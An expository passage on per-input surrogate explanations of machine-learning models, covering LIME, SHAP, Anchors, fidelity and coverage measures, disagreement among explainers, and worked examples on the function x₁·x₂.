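# Per-input surrogate explanations and the gap between local and global understanding

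## Explaining a model one input at a time

A per-input surrogate explanation is a simple model fitted to approximate a complicated one around a single input. The simple model is usually a weighted sum with only a handful of terms, so a person can read it, and its weights serve to explain the complicated model's output for that input. The two best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Both are still widely used. Of the 36 medical studies in the review *Explainable AI in healthcare*, about 21 used SHAP and about 11 used LIME.

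Both methods treat the trained model as a fixed function, f. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features (such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts), and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that the applicant will default. For a classifier with several classes, f(x) is the score for one of them.

Some functions need no separate explanation. In a linear model, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, each feature's weight is how much the output changes when that feature increases by one unit, whatever values the other features have. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A large neural network is also a formula, but a much harder one to understand. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that even with the code and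 every coefficient in view, the number of parameters and the complicated architecture make it very hard for a human to follow how the model reaches one prediction. Large language models can have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). The parameters' values start out random and are set by training, not by a designer.

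Anyone who wants to understand such an f has to work from a summary. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics of a dataset, because both reduce a very large object to a few numbers. Just as the mean of a dataset leaves out its spread, ten feature weights leave out most of f. These omissions are acceptable as long as the reader knows what the summary kept.

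### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one prediction, f(x), while a global explanation concerns the behaviour of f over the entire input space. Someone refused a loan wants a local explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as establishing a right to an explanation for people affected by such decisions.

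A hospital deciding whether to install a model instead needs to know how the model treats patients in general. Garreau and von Luxburg retell the story of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The likely reason is that asthmatics in the training data had received the quickest treatment. A hospital that used the model to set priorities would have made asthmatics wait. The faulty rule covers every asthmatic patient, but Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a local remedy, which is to explain a few cases and notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk in them.

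People often generalize from a few cases to a rule, partly because explaining the whole model is so difficult. According to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023), a main argument for local explanations is that a global explanation of a complex model may be hard to obtain.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method uses only the outputs of the model f, not its internals. The hope is that a function too complicated to summarise as a whole is nearly linear close to the input x.

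LIME first represents x in units that a person can recognise, such as the presence or absence of each word in a text or of each patch of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes thousands of copies of x with random subsets of these units switched off, runs f on each copy, and records the output. Finally, it fits a sparse linear model (one with few non-zero coefficients) to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to x.

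The chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook explains a spam filter's prediction for the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the five printed copies with words removed, the spam probability is 0.99 when "channel!" is present and 0.17 when it is absent. Copies that keep more of the original words get more weight in fitting the surrogate, with 0.86 for a copy that keeps six of the seven words and 0.57 for one that keeps four. The fitted surrogate gives "channel!" a weight of about 6.2 and gives "visit" and the winking face zero. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", the printed weights are all zero because the predicted class stays the same whichever word is removed. That explanation is accurate for this comment, but a reader can't learn from it what the filter looks for.

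In symbols, the explanation of x is

g_x = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here G is a family of simple models, such as linear functions or short decision trees, and g is any candidate from it. The winner, g_x, is the local surrogate. The function π_x(z) measures how close a perturbed copy z is to x. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ a width, so copies much further away than σ count for almost nothing. The loss L measures how badly g misses f over the copies:

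L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with z′ standing for the on/off description of z. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. In the sparse linear version it is zero up to a limit of K weights and infinite beyond. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fit the K weights by least squares. A larger K lets g follow f more closely and makes it harder to read.

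Whoever runs LIME therefore chooses the neighbourhood, often without noticing. For tabular data, the Python version sets the default width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, a figure Molnar could find no reason for. By default, it also divides each numerical feature into ranges, normally four, and tells the surrogate only whether a copy falls in the same range as x. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, as a result, with many samples the explanation depends only on which ranges x falls into. Two quite different inputs can share an explanation, and moving an input just across a boundary can change its explanation completely.

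### SHAP

In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should split its winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies his question to models, treating the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

This requires a value function v(S), the output one would expect from f knowing only the features in a set S:

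v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

When no features are known, v(∅) is the average prediction, which serves as the baseline, and when all are known, v equals f(x). An alternative definition fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the values of the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, and otherwise lead to different attributions.

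The SHAP value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second is the change in expected output when i is added to S. So φ_i is the average change in expected output from adding feature i when the features are added in random order.

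Lundberg and Lee give a toy example in which a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. Suppose a patient has both, and an unknown symptom counts as absent. If fever is revealed first, it adds 5. If it is revealed second, it changes the score from 5 to 2, a change of −3. Fever's attribution is the average of the two changes, which is 1. Cough also gets 1, and the two add up to the score of 2. This division is fair by Shapley's rules but easy to misread, because fever has a positive attribution even though curing it would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5.

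The sum comes out right in general:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − v(∅)

In each ordering, the successive changes add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy it along with two further conditions. A missing feature must get zero attribution, and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination, that feature's attribution must not decrease. Despite its name, local accuracy guarantees agreement with f only at x, not at nearby inputs.

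Computing the formula directly means evaluating 2^d sets, over a billion for 30 features. Kernel SHAP avoids this by turning the problem into a regression of LIME's form. The surrogate is g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φ_i over the features in S, the loss is again a weighted squared error, Ω is zero, and the weight of a set S is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that the solution is exactly the Shapley values, and a sample of the sets is enough for an estimate. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) describes a recent set-up: 400 sampled sets for each explained case, with 25 representative observations supplying values for the missing features. On a logistic regression, where an exact answer exists, the estimates were off by less than 0.000005.

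Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME and Kernel SHAP both approximate f by a simple function over a neighbourhood, but use different neighbourhoods. With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a set of one or three features a weight of 1/4, and a set of two a weight of 1/8. An input missing three of the four features therefore counts as much as an input missing only one, whereas LIME would give the first much less weight. Kernel SHAP gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to equal the baseline on the empty set and f(x) on the full set.

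SHAP is "local" in the sense that it explains a single prediction; it need not describe how the model behaves in a small region around the input. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses only x₁ and x₂ when a switch feature x₆ is negative, and only x₃ and x₄ when it is positive. For an input with negative x₆, changing x₃ has no effect, but x₃ still generally has a non-zero SHAP value, because SHAP averages over both halves of the model for feature sets that leave out x₆.

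The two methods also differ in what they return. LIME returns a function, while SHAP returns only d numbers about x. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) stresses that anyone can evaluate LIME's function at another input.

### A model small enough to check

For a real network nobody has the true global description to compare the local explanations with. A toy model does better here. Let

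f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂

with both inputs independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Pick any input (a, b) and write x₁ = a + u and x₂ = b + v, where u and v are the distances moved. Multiplying out gives

f = ab + b·u + a·v + u·v

The first three terms are linear in the moves. Together they form the surrogate:

g(x₁, x₂) = ab + b(x₁ − a) + a(x₂ − b)

This is the tangent plane at (a, b). It is also the best least-squares linear fit when the perturbations u and v are independent with mean zero, because the leftover u·v is then uncorrelated with u, v and the constant, so changing the weights cannot reduce the squared error. C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds continuous Gaussian noise to the input instead of switching features off, meets this condition. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that C-LIME's weights equal, in expectation, the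 gradient of f averaged over the same noise. The gradient of x₁·x₂ is (x₂, x₁), and its average around (a, b) is (b, a), which matches the two slopes above.

The surrogate at (0.8, 0.5) is 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.4. At (0.9, 0.6), that same surrogate gives 0.53, while the true value is 0.54.

The SHAP values take even less work. Each input averages zero, so v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = a·E[x₂] = 0 and v({2}) = 0, while v({1, 2}) = ab. Feature 1 adds nothing if it arrives first and ab if it arrives second. Hence

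φ₁ = φ₂ = ab/2

At (0.8, 0.5), each feature has a SHAP value of 0.2, and the two sum to the prediction, 0.4, minus a baseline of zero. The prediction and both SHAP values are the same at the opposite point, (−0.8, −0.5). But the slopes of LIME's surrogate change sign, to −0.5 and −0.8, because raising x₁ increases the output at the first input and decreases it at the second. LIME can therefore distinguish the two inputs, which SHAP cannot, but its surrogate for either one gives the wrong direction at the other.

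### From one explanation to many

Ribeiro and colleagues promised only that an explanation would match the model near its input, and warned that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". Features that matter across the whole model may not matter at a given x, and vice versa. In the same paper, however, they proposed explaining several representative predictions as a way to understand the model globally, and gave a procedure for choosing them.

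A single explanation can expose a problem with the whole model, which makes it tempting to generalize from one input. In "Why Should I Trust You?", a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. The suspicion this raised was sound, since the classifier scored only 57.3% on a fresh collection of religious and atheist web pages. But much of the evidence came from outside the explanation. A count over the dataset showed that "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those were in the atheism class.

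Researchers now also use arithmetic to move from local explanations to global ones. The freight study, for example, averages absolute SHAP values over many cases and treats the result as each feature's global importance. Researchers do something similar with attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrived at its output on one prompt. Günther and colleagues doubt that pointwise explanations can account for an arbitrarily complex function, however well each one scores for fidelity at its own input.

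The function f = x₁·x₂ has a linear surrogate at every point of the square, and each is as accurate near its point as a linear function can be. Someone with a thousand of these surrogates might notice that the slope for x₁ always equals the value of x₂, and guess that f is the product of the two. That guess is a claim about all of f, and no single surrogate contains it. A network with many thousands of inputs may have no such pattern, and it is unclear what someone could then learn about the whole network from its surrogates.

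## What it means for a local surrogate to be faithful

A surrogate is faithful if it agrees with the model f, but researchers check this agreement in different places. Some check only the explained input x, some average the agreement over a region around x, and some check only the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to x. A surrogate can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Agreement at the explained input

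The weakest test is pointwise agreement, g_x(x) = f(x), which a constant function can pass. For the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (0.8, 0.5), the surrogate g ≡ 0.4 matches the model at that input, but someone who already knows the prediction learns nothing from it. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) start their search for explanations from this constant function, with the prediction as its intercept and a weight of zero on every feature.

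A working explainer can also return a constant. In the same experiments, MAPLE, which uses a random forest to decide which points count as close to x, did this on a dataset of medical charges. It reproduced the predictions, but its average error nearby was about ten times that of the other methods.

SHAP's sum property is just as permissive. At (0.8, 0.5) the true SHAP values, 0.2 and 0.2, add up to the required 0.4, but so do 0.4 and 0, or 10 and −9.6. Lundberg and Lee's further conditions single out the first pair, but they don't concern nearby inputs, and SHAP doesn't define a region in which its explanation should hold. Koriche and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their comparison partly for this reason.

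An exact linear rewriting of a language model has the same limit, since it reproduces the model's output on only one prompt. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a pointwise explanation becomes informative only if the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

### Agreement over a neighbourhood

Neighbourhood fidelity asks for more. Let N_x be a distribution of points around x. The surrogate's error is then its average squared miss over those points:

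F(g_x) = E[(f(z) − g_x(z))²], with z drawn from N_x

For f = x₁·x₂, the surrogate at (a, b) is the tangent plane, and it misses the model by exactly u·v, where u and v are the distances moved. Take as the neighbourhood a box of half-width r, with u and v independent and uniform on [−r, r]. Each has a mean square of r²/3, so

F = E[u²] · E[v²] = r⁴/9

The variance of f over the whole square is 1/9, which is also the error of ignoring the input and always predicting the average output, zero. The surrogate's error is therefore r⁴ times that figure: one ten-thousandth for r = 0.1, and one sixteenth for r = 0.5. The smaller box covers only 1% of the square. (This measure holds the surrogate fixed and varies the input. Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity does the reverse, averaging over surrogates fitted near a fixed input.)

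A small error does not by itself mean that the surrogate has captured anything. In the same box, the constant surrogate g ≡ ab has an error of

(a² + b²)·r²/3 + r⁴/9

which also shrinks to nothing as r does. At (0.8, 0.5) with r = 0.1, the constant has an error of 0.003 and the tangent plane one of 0.00001. Both numbers look good. Only the comparison reveals that the tangent plane accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the box and the constant for none of it.

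At (0, 0) the tangent plane is the constant g = 0. Its error is r⁴/9, the same as everywhere else, but it accounts for none of the variation in f, however small the box. A fidelity score therefore means little unless we also know how much the model varies over the same neighbourhood.

### Who counts as a neighbour

The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to contain the changes that the reader cares about, so making it as small as possible doesn't avoid the problem of choosing it. For some models, a constant surrogate would then fit perfectly. A random forest's output, for example, is a step function, flat almost everywhere, so a constant has no error in a small enough box around a typical input.

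The width then affects the answer. Suppose LIME explains x₁·x₂ at (0.8, 0.5) by switching inputs off, where "off" means setting an input to zero, its average. The output is 0.4 with both inputs on and 0 in the other three cases. If a copy with n inputs off gets the weight exp(−n/σ²), the least-squares fit gives each feature a weight of

0.4 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

The value is nearly 0.4 for a very narrow kernel, 0.29 for σ = 1, and close to 0.2 for a very wide kernel. Each value comes from the best linear fit under that kernel's weighting.

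With its default kernel width, LIME is not very local on tabular data. It draws each column of a perturbed copy separately, so if every column has four equally common ranges, a copy falls in the same range as x in 25% of its columns on average. The kernel gives closer copies more weight, but with ten columns and the default width, this raises the average only to somewhat under 30%.

Drawing the columns separately also produces copies that resemble no real data, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. Training did not prepare the model for such inputs, but the surrogate still has to match its outputs on them. Someone can exploit this to make a discriminatory model look harmless, by having it give unbiased outputs on synthetic copies while it still discriminates against real people.

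Perturbations can also be too coarse. Han and colleagues point out that switching a feature on and off can miss its influence entirely when the model is periodic in that feature. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is zero whether the feature is on (x = 1) or off (x = 0), so LIME, Kernel SHAP and any other method that compares only these two cases will give it no weight. But the slope at x = 1 is −π, so a small change in x changes the output by about three times as much.

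Finally, explanations vary by chance, because two runs of LIME on the same input use different random copies and can return different weights. Han and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, LIME's implementations don't hold back any copies to test the fit, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample. Using more copies can solve this problem. When Koriche and colleagues fitted each explanation to 5,000 copies, the average error on fresh copies stayed within 0.005 of the error on the original ones. More copies also make the explanation more stable, but they don't show which neighbourhood to use.

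### Why explainers disagree

The framework in which Han and colleagues compare LIME with Kernel SHAP covers eight methods in all. They call it local function approximation. Each method picks the function

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, z)], with z drawn from N_x

where G is the family of linear functions and ℓ is a loss that measures the mismatch at z. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood N_x and the loss ℓ. LIME, C-LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion compare outputs, while the gradient-based methods compare slopes.

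Applied to x₁·x₂ at (0.8, 0.5), with zero as the "off" value, the methods give the following scores:

| Method | Inputs it uses | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny moves away from x | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gradient × Input | x scaled down very slightly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Occlusion | x with one feature off | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LIME (on/off, σ = 1) | x with any features off, weighted by closeness | 0.29 | 0.29 |
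| Integrated Gradients | x scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | x with any features off, Shapley weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |

By the first two methods, x₂ matters more; by the other five, the features tie. None of the methods has made a mistake.

The methods differ partly in what they measure. For a linear model with weights w, the gradient and SmoothGrad return w itself, while the other methods in the table return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues count returning the product as a failure, because they hold that if a model is simple enough to be its own explanation, the explanation should reproduce the model. They therefore recommend methods that add continuous noise when the inputs are continuous. Their principle is reasonable for readers who want to know what would happen if a feature changed, but those who want to know how much a feature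 contributed to this output may well want the product.

The framework also yields a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over the whole input space. No matter how accurate g_x is on its own neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood of x is at least d(f, G). Han and colleagues prove this by taking the second neighbourhood to be the straight line from x to the input where g_x has its largest error.

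No linear function can approximate x₁·x₂ with a squared error below 1 at all four corners of the square, so d(f, G) = 1. The surrogate from (0.8, 0.5) does much worse than this minimum. At (−1, −1) it gives −1.7 and the model gives 1, so its squared error is 7.29.

The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may cover the entire input space. The theorem can therefore hold even when a surrogate is excellent everywhere near x. In practice, nobody can call an explanation the best one without saying for which neighbourhood.

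The choice of disturbance also affects tests of explanations, and in a test by Han and colleagues it largely decided which methods did best. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained 100 of its predictions with several methods. For each method, they disturbed the features it ranked lowest, which should change the output very little. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and the two input-scaling methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

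For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs. They didn't expect the raw numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

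Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. For a classifier of news articles, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure, because two nearly equal features can swap places without meaningfully changing the explanation. Other results are harder to dismiss, such as those for a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. There, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants.

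Agreement between methods also depended on the units of explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve conflicts between explanations, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree about it more often. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement between two explainers is not evidence that either is faithful, since both may leave out the same thing.

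### Features that interact

Additive explanations, which give each feature one number and add the numbers up, always leave out interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. LIME's weights were −0.16 for his age, 0.41 for his sex and −0.03 for his ticket class, while the SHAP values all had the opposite signs, at 0.41, −0.09 and 0.24.

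To find out why, Gosiewska and Biecek revealed the boy's features to the model one at a time. When they revealed his sex, then class, then age, second class lowered his chances by 7 percentage points and his age raised them by 81. When they revealed his sex, then age, then class, his age raised them by 27 points and second class by another 48. Second class lowers the chances of a passenger of unknown age but greatly raises those of a small child, so no single number can correctly describe the effect of class. SHAP averages over all the orders. The interaction between age and class doesn't by itself explain the disagreement over the boy's sex, and LIME's positive weight for being male remains puzzling.

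In x₁·x₂, the interaction is the term u·v left over after a linear approximation, where u and v are the changes in x₁ and x₂. This term is negligible in a small box around the input. Methods that switch whole features off make large changes by design, so the interaction never becomes negligible for them.

Gosiewska and Biecek propose reporting a strongly interacting pair of features as a single item. They tested this on 28 datasets, with 50 explanations per dataset for each type of model. By the counts in their tables, they found interactions in about half of the explanations of random forests, but also in about 15% of the explanations of models that cannot contain any, which they attribute to correlations in the data. The benchmark supports the claim that interactions are common, but not a precise estimate of their frequency.

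### Accurate on average, wrong where it counts

An average over a neighbourhood can hide errors in the part that matters most to the reader. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the explanation gives weight to only two facts, that the applicant earns at least 65,000 and that their debts are at most 30% of income. The applicant will naturally infer that anyone else who matches on both facts would be approved. Koriche and colleagues measure how often such an inference fails. If the model would refuse 2% of the applicants who match, the explanation has a relevance error of 0.02.

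They describe each input as a list of yes/no facts coded +1 and −1, and an explanation as a list of weights w, at most k of them non-zero. The surrogate's output for z is the weighted sum w·z. The two errors are

fidelity error: F(w) = E[¼(w·z − f(z))²]

relevance error: R(w) = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x]

The factor ¼ makes the loss equal to 1 when the model gives x and z opposite labels. The condition after the bar restricts the average to inputs that the surrogate does not distinguish from x. For a constant surrogate, that includes every input, so it scores badly wherever the model's output varies. The limit on k matters because without it, an explanation could list every feature, match only x, and have zero relevance error.

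Computing the best explanation by relevance is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise fidelity error instead and prove a link between the two. It holds for surrogates that also satisfy w·x = f(x), the pointwise agreement that looked so weak on its own:

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F(w)

The parameter σ sets how tightly the neighbourhood clusters around x. At σ = 1, each feature of a neighbour has about a 27% chance of differing from x. The proof uses the inputs that the surrogate cannot distinguish from x. The surrogate outputs f(x) on all of them, so its error there is exactly the relevance error. These inputs make up at least a share (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the neighbourhood, and their average error cannot exceed the overall average error divided by that share.

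For k = 5 and σ = 1, the share is at least 21% and the multiplier is 4.79. A fidelity error of 0.10 therefore allows a relevance error of up to 0.48, even when the surrogate reproduces the prediction exactly. A small relevance error doesn't guarantee a small fidelity error, since a surrogate can be accurate on the inputs it groups with x and poor everywhere else.

Koriche and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, explaining ten inputs for each with five weights per explanation. LIME's prediction at x differed from the model's in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the difference was more than half the distance between the two classes. LIME still often had the lower fidelity error, because its method allowed it to trade accuracy at x for accuracy elsewhere. Its advantage in fidelity tended to increase with its error at x, with a correlation of 0.92.

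The order reversed when the methods were compared on relevance. LIME did worse than the exact version of the paper's own method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last. On the Nomao dataset, LIME had a lower fidelity error (0.190 against 0.227) but a higher relevance error (0.405 against 0.225). This means that about 40% of the neighbours that LIME's surrogate could not distinguish from x received the opposite label. On all four datasets where the paper varied the sample size, LIME's relevance error with 100,000 copies was still higher than that of the paper's methods with 100.

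Koriche and colleagues designed their methods with relevance in mind and ran LIME on its default settings, so the comparison somewhat favored their methods. Results also varied widely between inputs. On Nomao, the standard deviation of LIME's relevance error was 0.244. The consistency across datasets is more persuasive than any single gap, and at the median LIME's relevance error was 1.3 times theirs. The broader point doesn't depend on LIME, because the inequality allows a good average even when results on a subset are bad.

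### Scoring without an answer key

All the scores so far compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's. Many evaluations instead try to measure whether the explanation names the features that mattered for this prediction. The direct test would compare the explanation with each feature's true importance, but Akhavan Rahnama observes that anyone who could extract that from the model would not need the explanation.

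Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and these suffer from what Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem: when an explanation scores badly, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model. A common test replaces the supposedly important features with a neutral value, giving x′, and computes

|f(x′) − f(x)| / |x − x′|

If an explanation is good, removing the features it marks as important should change the prediction a lot. In Akhavan Rahnama's example, an image classifier recognises a photograph of an indigo bunting, and LIME correctly marks the patches showing the bird's body as important. The classifier still predicts a bird when the body is blanked out, so LIME gets a poor score. But the reason may be that the classifier responds unreliably to an altered picture unlike anything in its training data.

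Fixing the neighbourhood in advance removes some of this difficulty. If the question is how f behaves on pictures with patches blanked out, then f's output on such a picture is the correct answer by definition, however strange, and an explanation that fails to predict it is unfaithful. But few people who ask why a classifier recognised a bird are asking about blanked-out pictures, so the faithfulness score, though valid for those pictures, doesn't answer their question.

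Synthetic data doesn't solve the problem, because the network may not learn the rule that generated the data. A researcher can generate data by a known rule, train a network on it, and check whether explanations recover the rule. But if the rule uses only x₁ and the network has learned to rely on a correlated feature, x₂, an explanation that names x₂ is right about the network and still fails the test.

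Akhavan Rahnama finds one kind of test that avoids the blame problem. The tester explains a model whose workings are already known, such as a logistic regression, and compares the explanation with the model's own weights. This kind of test has limits too. In the freight study, for instance, Kernel SHAP's near-perfect accuracy on a logistic regression is good evidence that its sampling works, but much weaker evidence about a neural network, where features interact and there are no known weights to compare with.

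## How much of the input space each surrogate covers

A surrogate that is faithful near x helps with other inputs only if they are also near x. Its coverage is the share of the data in the region where it applies. Two explanations with equal fidelity can have very different coverage, since one may hold for a third of a bank's applicants and the other for a single applicant.

### Coverage and locality

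Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define a local explanation as a pair (R_x, g_x). R_x is a region containing x, and g_x is a simple function that should match f inside it. If the data come from a distribution μ, the coverage of the explanation, which they call its local mass, is

Λ(x) = Pr[x′ ∈ R_x], with x′ drawn from μ

Locality is the smallest coverage over all inputs that can occur:

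Λ = inf over x of Λ(x)

A lower value means the explanations are more local. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg introduced the measure because it governs how much data an outsider needs to check a set of explanations.

Neither extreme of coverage is useful. If R_x contains only x, the surrogate g_x only has to match f at x, which a constant function can do. If R_x contains every input, g_x has to replace f altogether. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat coverage as a property of an explanation, not as a score to maximise.

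For f = x₁·x₂, with inputs uniform on the square, a box of half-width 0.1 around (0.8, 0.5) covers 1% of the data. Only a quarter of a box that size around the corner (1, 1) lies inside the square, so it covers 0.25%. If every input gets a box of this size, the locality is 0.0025, even though most of the boxes cover 1%.

### What a wider region costs

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage. For x₁·x₂, the tangent plane's maximum error within a box of half-width r is r², which is also the share of the square that the box covers. The maximum error is therefore 0.01 at 1% coverage and 0.25 at 25% coverage. A more complex surrogate with a product term would cover the whole square without error, but its reader would have to understand an interaction.

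Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They fitted linear surrogates (logistic regressions) to 2,000 points drawn from circles of various sizes around one input. The first feature had a positive weight in the widest circle and a negative weight in the smaller ones. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank, until both fidelity and the weights settled. A weight also changed sign with the radius when they averaged 500 surrogates at each size, so chance in the sampling doesn't explain the reversal.

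They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of radii instead of looking for one right radius. This seems sensible, since a sign that holds across many radii is safer to generalize than one that holds at only one. But the radius alone doesn't determine how much of the data a circle contains.

### Stated and unstated regions

Ribeiro and colleagues followed LIME in 2018 with Anchors, a method whose explanations include their own region. An anchor is a rule, such as a minimum income and a maximum level of debt for a loan applicant, under which the prediction almost always stays the same. *MAnchors* (2025) gives the definition of a rule's precision:

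Precision(r) = Pr[f(z) = f(x)], with z drawn from the perturbed inputs that satisfy r

A rule's coverage measures how much of the input space satisfies it. Anchors selects the rule with the greatest coverage among those that, with high probability, reach a required precision. The required precision is 0.95 by default.

Suppose a classifier outputs only whether x₁·x₂ is positive. At (0.8, 0.5), the rule "both inputs are positive" has 100% precision and covers 25% of the square. Dropping either condition doubles the coverage and halves the precision. Four such rules, one for each quadrant, describe the classifier completely. Four are enough because each rule only has to predict the sign of the product, so the rules don't show how the product changes within a quadrant.

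Anchors doesn't always measure coverage, because for text this requires a collection of documents that is often unavailable. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default code instead looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, because shorter rules tend to cover more. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors by the same team, used the same shortcut. For images, Anchors superimposes parts of the explained picture on other pictures. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg object that the resulting region contains completely unrealistic images, so its true coverage is extremely small.

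Coverage also depends on the model. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports relatively high coverage when Anchors explained decision trees and random forests, but not when it explained LightGBM, a more complex ensemble of trees. For LightGBM, the paper's own method covered more of the data than Anchors did on every dataset where it ran. But it had no precision threshold, and its precision was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, so the extra coverage may come partly from accepting less precise explanations.

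LIME doesn't set a boundary on where its explanation applies, because its kernel gives every perturbed copy of x some weight, however distant. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) sets a boundary afterwards by searching for a large box around x in which the surrogate stays within a chosen error of f on, say, 99% of the volume. Checking one box with 99% confidence takes 459 random points, all of which must fall within that error, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

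Finding the largest box is harder. For x₁·x₂ at the centre of the square, with an allowed error of 0.01, a box with half-widths 0.1 and 0.1 covers 1% of the square. So does a box with half-widths 1 and 0.01, or 0.01 and 1, and these two thin boxes share 1% of their area. The number of such alternatives grows with the number of features. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of model evaluations needed grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and 155 million for 30. Their algorithm finds a box for each feature separately and then merges them step by step, which yields a large box but not necessarily the largest.

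### Fitting the region to the model

Other methods try to choose a better region in the first place. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that LIME fails when its kernel is very narrow. On a random forest that classified wines, a width of 0.1 gave every feature a weight of zero. LIME draws its copies without regard to the kernel's width and weights them afterwards, so a narrow kernel leaves almost all the weight on x itself, and a single point can't determine any slopes. S-LIME draws the copies at a distance from x that matches the width.

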